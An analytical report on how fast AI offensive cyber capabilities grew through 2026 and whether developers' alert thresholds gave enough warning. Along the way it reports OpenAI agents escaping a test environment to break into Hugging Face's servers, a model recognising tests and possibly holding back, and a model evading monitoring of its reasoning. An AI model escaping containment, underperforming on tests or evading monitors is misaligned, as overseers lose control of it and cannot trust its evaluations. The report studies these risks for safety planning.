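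Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later did a larger study with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when Lyptus allowed them two million tokens per task.

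A model's horizon also depends on which people are timed. Petrov and Volkov calculated a cyber horizon from the times of the top 1% of human teams in a competition. Those teams work faster than most professionals, so the same model gets a shorter horizon. This makes it risky to compare horizons from different studies, but it needn't affect the doubling time if each study times the same kind of people throughout.

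For each doubling time, the last two columns below show the growth over a six-month test interval and how long a 1.7x margin would last. That margin is just wide enough for six months at the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025.

| Series | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Life of a 1.7x margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months | 1.9x | 4.8 months |
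| METR, software, since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months | 2.6x | 3.2 months |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months | 4.2x | 2.2 months |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 1.7x | 6 months |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 2.4x | 3.5 months |
| Peters, cyber | 50% | About 5 months | 2.3x | 3.8 months |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 2.1x | 4.3 months |

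### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and sets its alert using AISI's November estimate that horizons double every 8 months. At that rate, horizons grow 1.7x between tests, so the developer places the alert 1.7x below the capability threshold. If horizons actually double every 4.7 months, they grow 2.4x between tests and the margin lasts about three and a half months. A model that was just under the alert at one test could pass the threshold two and a half months before the next.

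This leaves no margin for better elicitation. The Decoder reports that Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or 3.4x, by allowing ten million tokens per task instead of two million. That equals about eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If the developer had tested with the smaller budget and attackers used the larger one, a margin of 1.7x or 2.4x would already be exceeded on the day of release.

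| Margin | Life at an 8-month doubling | Life at a 4.7-month doubling | Life at 4.7 months, after a 3.4x elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8 months | 4.7 months | None |
| 4x | 16 months | 9.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 8x | 24 months | 14.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 16x | 32 months | 18.8 months | 10.5 months |

An 8x margin would last two years at the slower rate with perfect elicitation. At the faster rate and with the elicitation gap, it would run out just before the next six-monthly test. On the same assumptions, covering the nine months in the earlier example would take a margin of about 13x, before any allowance for test error. The last column is approximate because it combines a gain in 50% horizons with a trend in 80% horizons. A developer that already tests with large token budgets could leave out most of the 3.4x elicitation gap.

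The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of the companies' actual margins. The 6x buffer of 2023 covered about eight months. Horizons that double every 4.7 months grow 3.2x in that time, slightly less than GPT-5.3-Codex gained from a larger token budget alone. OpenAI's forecast of High gave 11 weeks' notice, during which horizons would grow about 1.5x at the same rate.

Google's margin looks better on this measure. Gemini models spent 11 months above the alert threshold without, in Google's judgment, reaching the CCL. If their horizons grew at the rate AISI measured, they grew about 5x in that time. The original margin would then be wider than 5x, unless the redefined CCL was further away than the original or Gemini's cyber skill grew more slowly than the frontier as a whole.

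A margin that gives a developer enough time may still be too short for defenders elsewhere. Safeguards on a hosted model protect them only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in July 2026 AISI put the lag of open-weight models behind frontier models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the new lag is about one to one and a half doublings.

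### Progress between generations was not smooth

All of this assumes steady growth, which the 2026 results fit badly. With AISI's small token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the leading models should have reached about 52 minutes by May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview was completing every attempt at tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, which suggests growth of about 30x in eight months, enough to exhaust even a 16x margin.

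The 30x figure is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend line and the six longest tasks may happen to suit AI. But the trend predicts growth of only 3.3x, and such errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. This looks like the kind of jump in a single skill that Shah and colleagues allowed for.

AISI spent five months building a harder network test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had done so.

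Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its machines. The models had to recover the research domain administrator's password hash, a stored form of the password that an attacker can reuse. AISI gave them the goal but no hints, and had not planted a route for them to find.

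| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had done better than any other model on "The Last Ones", but it never solved Zero Energy. Its successor solved Zero Energy every time, so an alert threshold based on completed runs would have given no warning. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs might have given some warning, just as partial scores would have helped with Gemini 3 Pro.

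A network misconfiguration made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models had access to internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, according to an AISI explanation quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show what the models can do once an attacker is inside the network, but provide little evidence about whether they can break in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

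*2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the results from cursdeguvernare.ro, says that progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them. If specialists with access to many companies' models were repeatedly surprised, a developer should not base its margin on a single best estimate of the growth rate. Using METR's fastest rate instead of AISI's November estimate would raise the allowance for six months of growth from 1.7x to 4.2x. The larger allowance would have been prudent in early 2026, but still too small for the growth that followed.

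### How well coding progress predicts cyber progress

Margins would be easier to manage if developers could use progress in coding, which they follow closely, to estimate how fast cyber skill is growing, and the two rates are fairly close. AISI calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the software figure to four months, so the model was ahead of the trend in both fields, but it changed the software figure much less than the cyber one.

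Older British figures are consistent with this. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Success on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to over 40% in two years. The two increases are nearly equal on the log-odds scale that METR uses, at about 2.3 and 2.5.

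The link between coding and cyber ability makes sense because hackers read and write a lot of code, and both kinds of work require a model to keep track of a long plan. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber was GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called the most capable coding agent to date. But part of the agreement arises because METR's original suite included cybersecurity tasks, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes. AISI could not tell whether models failed its network tests because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long attack.

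Cyber and software time horizons have grown at similar rates, but the measured cyber horizons are shorter. Peters found a cyber horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, while METR measured a software horizon of about two hours for o3, a leading model of that period. Lyptus measured a hacking horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6, shorter than the software horizon METR had measured for the older Opus 4.5. Differences in human completion times and token budgets probably explain part of the gap. GPT-5.2-Codex, a model built for programming, did well on single security skills, but Irregular found that it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios.

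Coding progress can therefore help a developer estimate how quickly a margin is shrinking, but not how much of it is left. If a new version's coding horizon has grown by more than the six-month allowance, the developer should repeat its cyber tests at once.

### Reasons to doubt that real danger grew as fast

A broader measure shows no sudden acceleration in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using statistics similar to those behind the time horizon but without data on how long tasks take humans. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady growth is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because in METR's formula equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. It suggests that the jump in AISI's results was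 specific to cyber skill or to AISI's tests. But it offers little reassurance about cyber margins, because an average over many subjects can grow steadily even when progress in one of them is rapid.

The tests are also tidier than real work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. AISI's first two networks had no defenders, and the models already had access when they started. Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff to notice and respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security reports that AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords and had not installed the latest security updates.

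Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports.

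Most of these objections concern how dangerous models are at a given score and don't show that models are improving more slowly. If a model needs twice the test score to be dangerous against real defences, the capability threshold is further away, but a margin below it still shrinks at the same rate. The margin would last longer only if the skills that matter in real attacks were growing more slowly than the test scores.

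Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evading detection hardly changed, rising from 51% to 52%, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If attackers' main difficulty is staying hidden, the real danger may have grown much less between those two models than AISI's network results suggest.

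But a skilled attacker can handle evasion and leave the rest to the model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* indicates how quickly AI's help to human attackers improved. In its experiment, novices and technically trained people using chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025 found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours. With later agents, people with no cyber expertise could solve them all. RAND cautions that such puzzles don't measure what defenders gain from the same tools.

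## April to December 2026: models that could no longer be shown to be below the thresholds

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted access to the cyber abilities of a new model. OpenAI rated its model Critical, the highest level in its framework. Google could no longer rule out that its model had reached the cyber critical capability level (CCL), and Anthropic acted without a formal threshold. Their warnings had come two to 16 months earlier.

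### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of trusted organisations. Security specialists fear that people could use such models to break into banks, hospitals and government systems, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the rollout of the Mythos models caused friction with the US government, amid concern that Chinese and Russian agencies, among others, might misuse them.

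Anthropic had entered 2026 without a formal cyber threshold, so it had no alert with a lead time to measure. The nearest equivalent was its statement in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the company's cyber tests. Outsiders could learn from this that Anthropic could no longer track progress, but not that a much stronger model was about two months away. A margin based on past growth would probably have failed too, because AISI found Mythos Preview well above AISI's trend lines.

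A developer can decide to restrict a release after testing the finished model, so the decision doesn't depend on a forecast. Defenders can then start repairing their software before attackers have the same tool. But this head start lasts only until someone else offers a comparable model. On 2 September, Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a small model tuned for security work. Android Authority reported that it scored 86.2% on a benchmark for finding flaws in C and C++ code, ahead of Anthropic's later Mythos 5. One benchmark for finding flaws is weak evidence of a model's ability to exploit them, and Google also restricted its model. Still, five months is a short time for a hospital or a water company to fix old software.

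### OpenAI reaches the top of its scale

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began rolling out the model to selected organisations two days later. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

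*Prepameten model umetne inteligence* reports that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. The attack took place in mid-July, less than four weeks before OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part.

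Most of the margins in this field concern what customers might do with a model after its release, but the harm at Hugging Face came from a test. A developer that worries about a model's cyber ability at release should also worry about it during testing. A warning level can help prevent harm from tests only if it also triggers stronger containment inside the company before the riskiest ones begin. In February, OpenAI had decided that its framework did not require the internal safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It may have had better safeguards by July, and nobody can say whether the missing ones would have stopped the attack.

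Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning intended for deployed models. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Under the sizing rule, a pause can make up for a margin that was too narrow, because it stops the company's own capability growth while staff work on safeguards. OpenAI needed that time because it had publicly forecast reaching High but not Critical.

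The pause was less useful to everyone else. Outside defenders had 25 days between the first public statement about Critical and the formal designation, and other developers' models kept improving in the meantime.

About seven months separated OpenAI's first High model from its first Critical one. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons grow about 2.8x in that period, which is surprisingly little given how differently OpenAI describes the two levels. High was a poor early warning of Critical, whether because capability grew much faster than the trend, as AISI's results with Astra suggest, or because the two levels were closer together than their definitions imply.

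### Google's smaller models between February and September

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, followed by a series of Flash models, which are smaller than its Pro models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) dates from May. Gemini 3.6 Flash and a restricted model called 3.5 Flash Cyber followed in July, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out only three weeks later (The Next Web, 2026).

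Cyber skill rose quickly within this series. On a test of finding real flaws in code written in more than 20 programming languages, 3.5 Flash Cyber succeeded 46.6% of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 58.9% and 3.8 Flash Cyber 71%, according to Android Authority. The two Cyber models make the fairest comparison because Google tuned both for security, and the odds of success nearly tripled between them in about six weeks.

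The software around the models also affected their performance. Google DeepMind (2026) let its security agent CodeMender call 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times before writing one final report. With this setup, the small model did about as well as much larger ones on CyberGym, although rival developers reported their own models' scores. A policy that reserves full testing for the largest models could miss this kind of gain.

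Google's framework partly guards against that. Staff decide whether an update needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one, so several small improvements should eventually trigger a new assessment. Google DeepMind may also run the quicker check on models below the frontier. For the smallest model in the series, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seems reasonable for a model meant to be cheap and light. It is less obvious that this would have been reasonable for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

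Google also changed its safeguards during these months. Its *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes "enhanced" protection against cyber misuse that made Gemini 3.6 Flash substantially harder to jailbreak. Google also trained the model to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Google DeepMind's card for that model, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, states that the company had "recently strengthened" its safeguards. The cards for the next two models, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, repeat this statement, so it is unclear whether Google had improved the safeguards once or three times.

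### Gemini 4 Argon and the simulated attacks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It published the model's 217-page safety report on 13 October, the same day as a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The report's cyber chapter covers threat models, elicitation and outside testing. Separate sections deal with how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and resist jailbreaks.

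According to accounts of the results, Argon completed all 12 simulated end-to-end attacks, compared with five for the previous generation. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 simulated attacks in version 2 of the key skills benchmark. Both sets test whole attacks, but it is unclear whether the 12 are the earlier 13 with one removed or a new set.

If the challenges are the same, Google's models went from zero to a full score in 11 months. If Google built a new set, only the rise from five to 12 is a fair comparison. Even on the same challenges, some of the rise could come from better testing. Since April, Google's framework has included an instruction for testers to use suitable amounts of computation while the model runs, which matters most in long simulated attacks. Argon can also write up to a million tokens in one response, while earlier Gemini models stopped at 64,000.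 An agent can respond many times during an attack, so this limit doesn't cap the whole attack, but raising it gives the model more room to reason at each step.

Which model counts as the "previous generation" matters almost as much. The blogger thezvi complained that the report sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, in ways that favour Argon. If Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the five attacks, a model that could carry out whole simulated attacks had been on sale for nearly eight months. If Gemini 3.8 Flash did, the number of completed attacks rose from five to 12 between releases about four weeks apart.

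Argon's perfect score leaves some doubt about its reliability. If the 12 challenges are a random sample of such attacks, the score is statistically compatible with a model that can complete only about 78% of them. The score also does not show how much harder an attack Argon could complete. Google's end-to-end test had become too easy, as version 1 of the key skills benchmark had before it.

Some further evidence comes from real software. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* reports Google's claim that Argon can find, confirm and repair serious flaws without human help. The security company Wiz used Argon to find a flaw that earlier frontier models had missed. The flaw exposed patients' personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, so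 outsiders can't check how hard it was to find.

thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this changes its behaviour. Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching the company's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model may be able to get around basic oversight. A model that notices a test and holds back would look less capable than it is, which makes the tests harder to trust. Argon had little room to hold back on the simulated attacks, where it scored 12 out of 12, so this concern matters more for the outside tests and any harder benchmark in future.

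### Had Argon reached the CCL or only approached it?

Google wrote that it could not rule out Argon "approaching" the cyber CCL without safeguards. Taken literally, this is weaker than its 2025 finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that has crossed an alert threshold is by definition approaching the CCL, and Google's models had been above that threshold for a year and a half.

Google's actions suggest a more serious finding. It held back the general release and wrote safety cases, which its framework requires only when a model has reached a CCL. thezvi took the summary to mean that Argon had potentially crossed important thresholds. The most natural interpretation is that Google treated Argon as though it had reached the cyber CCL but did not claim that it had.

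The safeguards are the same whether Argon has reached Google's cyber level or is only approaching it, but the difference matters under the EU's Code of Practice. The Next Web notes that Google joined the Code on 30 July 2025, and the Code requires a signatory to define at least one level of cyber capability that its model has not reached. Version 3.1 of Google's framework has only one cyber level, so Google needs to define a higher one if Argon has already reached it.

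Google once said it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later concluded that it had not. If Google reaches a similar conclusion about Argon, outsiders will see that the lead time of its cyber alert was longer than it first appeared. Google could prevent later arguments about this by stating clearly which level it assumed when it wrote the safety case.

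### A release in phases

Google first released Argon to its own staff and to members of its Fairwind Program, a scheme for vetted cyber defenders. They received a version without the cyber guardrails. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Google had opened the programme on 3 September with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and had since signed up more than 650 organisations. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get Argon next, followed by everyone else.

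This order was sensible because Google could test its vetting on a weaker model for four weeks before relying on it for a stronger one, and defenders got the new tool first. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. The safety report came out 13 days after the first outside users got the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was up to about six weeks, during which anyone could already use the model.

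But 650 organisations is a lot to trust with a model that has no cyber guardrails. One careless employee at one of them could expose it to an attacker. Google DeepMind allows "low-risk" releases, such as those to "a small number of trusted testers", to skip the full capability assessment if the responsible body would accept the risk even assuming that the model had reached the CCL. There is no sign that Google misused this exception, since it may have finished the full assessment before 30 September, and it may have given Argon to only some Fairwind members. The wording of the exception is still loose enough to be a problem.

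The framework also requires little for internal use. It requires deployment safeguards against misuse only before external release, on the grounds that background checks and access restrictions are sufficient against insiders. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon by the end of September. Google runs monitors that read the model's reasoning and watch its actions, and they can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. That gives some protection against a long, complicated attack like the one on Hugging Face, but only as long as evading the monitors continues to reduce the model's performance.

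Argon was the first cyber model for which the power to stop a release mattered, but it is hard to tell who had that power. frontierrisk had already pointed out in its review of version 3.1 that the framework does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### How much notice the warnings gave

The table gives the time from the first public warning until the developer could no longer show that its model was below the formal level. OpenAI has a second date for Critical because it later confirmed the level.

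| Developer and level | First warning | Formal level in doubt or reached | Time between | Safeguards at the warning | Safeguards at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber CCL, counted from the Gemini 2.5 report | 17 June 2025 | 13 October 2026 | 16 months | Work speeding up | Classifiers, monitoring, account enforcement, safety case, phased release |
| Google, cyber CCL, counted from the score of zero | November 2025 | 13 October 2026 | 11 months | Refusal training and request filters | As above |
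| OpenAI, High | 18 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 11 weeks | Partly built | Refusal training, two-stage monitor, identity checks for high-risk work |
| OpenAI, Critical, counted from the first High model | 5 February 2026 | 7 August 2026, confirmed 1 September | 6 to 7 months | Those for High | Paused work, refusals of advanced requests, full abilities for a few testers |
| Anthropic, no formal level | 5 February 2026 (tests saturated) | April 2026 (restricted release) | 2 months | None tied to a cyber threshold | Access for trusted organisations only |

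Some of the starting points are better warnings than others. Google's June 2025 report said that a later model might reach the CCL, and OpenAI said much the same about High in November. The other three rows start from events that are recognisable as warnings mainly in hindsight. Google presented the score of zero as reassurance, so the 11 months in that row are how long the reassurance lasted.

At AISI's doubling time, horizons grow about 10.6x in Google's 16 months. The earlier nine-month example needed a margin of only 3.8x to cover growth, or about 13x to also cover the elicitation gap that Lyptus found. Google's alert therefore came early enough for a developer that tests well, and only slightly too late for one that tests with small budgets.

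### Early warning, luck or a moved threshold?

The case that Google's alert worked is fairly strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered it in spring 2025. By that August Google said it had cyber safeguards in place, and it kept them in place for more than a year before a model appeared that might have reached the cyber CCL. When Argon arrived, Google already had a vetting programme, misuse filters and a team that knew how to test them. No Gemini model that might have reached the cyber CCL went on general sale before Google had prepared safeguards for it.

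However, Google was still hardening its safeguards and adjusting the guardrails on 30 September, 15 months after it said it was speeding up this work. Some of this late work was unavoidable, because nobody can fully test protection for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it shows that a long warning is not enough by itself. The phased release made up for the unfinished work, and Google could have used it without any alert.

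The length of the warning seems to have been partly luck. Google had thought it possible that a revised model would reach the CCL within a few months, but 16 months passed before there was doubt about whether a model had reached it. Google's June 2025 report gave no calculation that would have predicted so long a delay. The timing of its releases also happened to help. From May to early September 2026, the new models in its main line were Flash models, and a larger one in early summer could have shortened the warning by several months. Even the worst outcome would have been made milder by safeguards of some kind that were in place from August 2025, though how good they were at that time is unknown.

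Google dropped one cyber level and rewrote the other, so the charge that the margin lasted because Google moved the threshold has to be checked separately for each. The old definition of the rewritten level required a model to cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that 3.8 Flash Cyber found a critical flaw in under two hours, when such research usually takes months. If "months" means two months of full-time work, or about 320 hours, the model was about 160 times as fast as usual.

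That sounds like far more than tenfold, but it applies to only one stage. If a stage makes up a share s of an attack's total cost and a model makes that stage k times cheaper, the new total is

1 − s + s/k

of the old one. With k = 160, the total falls to a tenth only if s is at least 0.91. Finding the flaw would have to account for 91% of the cost of the attack, which is unlikely for attacks that Google itself divides into seven phases. So this result does not show that a Gemini model had met the old definition before Argon. Argon itself, which completed every stage of every simulated attack, might well have met both definitions at about the same time.

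The critics have a better case on Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which Google dropped. It covered models that could make complete attacks on weakly defended organisations drastically cheaper. The previous generation's five completed attacks are direct evidence of that ability. The absence of human defenders in simulated networks weakens this evidence less than usual, because many weakly defended organisations have nobody watching their networks either. Under version 2.0, Google would at least have had to explain why that generation was still below the level. The September 2025 revision therefore probably made the record look better than the old rules would have, though by how much depends on which model completed the five attacks.

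By 2026, a second alert set at the first completed simulated attack would have been a more useful warning. The previous generation of models would have triggered it, giving the public six weeks to eight months of notice before the report on Argon, depending on the model, and the warning would have been based on a result that anyone could understand.

thezvi takes a middle position on all three companies. He thinks their practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that they increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgment, and that none of them will commit to anything. He expects this to work at a company with a strong safety culture and to fail completely at one that only wants to look safe. The lead times fit his view. OpenAI had no alert level below Critical and paused anyway, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold at all and restricted its model anyway. What protected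 the public in those two cases was a decision made late, by people who could have decided otherwise.

### No level left to warn about

Once a model reaches the highest published level, there is no higher threshold from which to measure a margin. OpenAI's highest level is Critical. In AISI's December results, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest network test in little more than a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed. This improvement came in less than three months, and OpenAI's framework has no higher level to describe it. Google has the same problem if Argon has reached the company's only cyber CCL.

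A level above Critical is unnecessary only if the strictest safeguards, which Critical models already get, work equally well at any level of ability. A monitor that catches most misuse of Argon may miss more from a model that is better at hiding its reasoning, and relying on the vetting of 650 organisations may be reckless with a more capable model. A higher level could mark the ability at which the present safeguards would no longer be enough, and an alert below it would give staff time to replace them.
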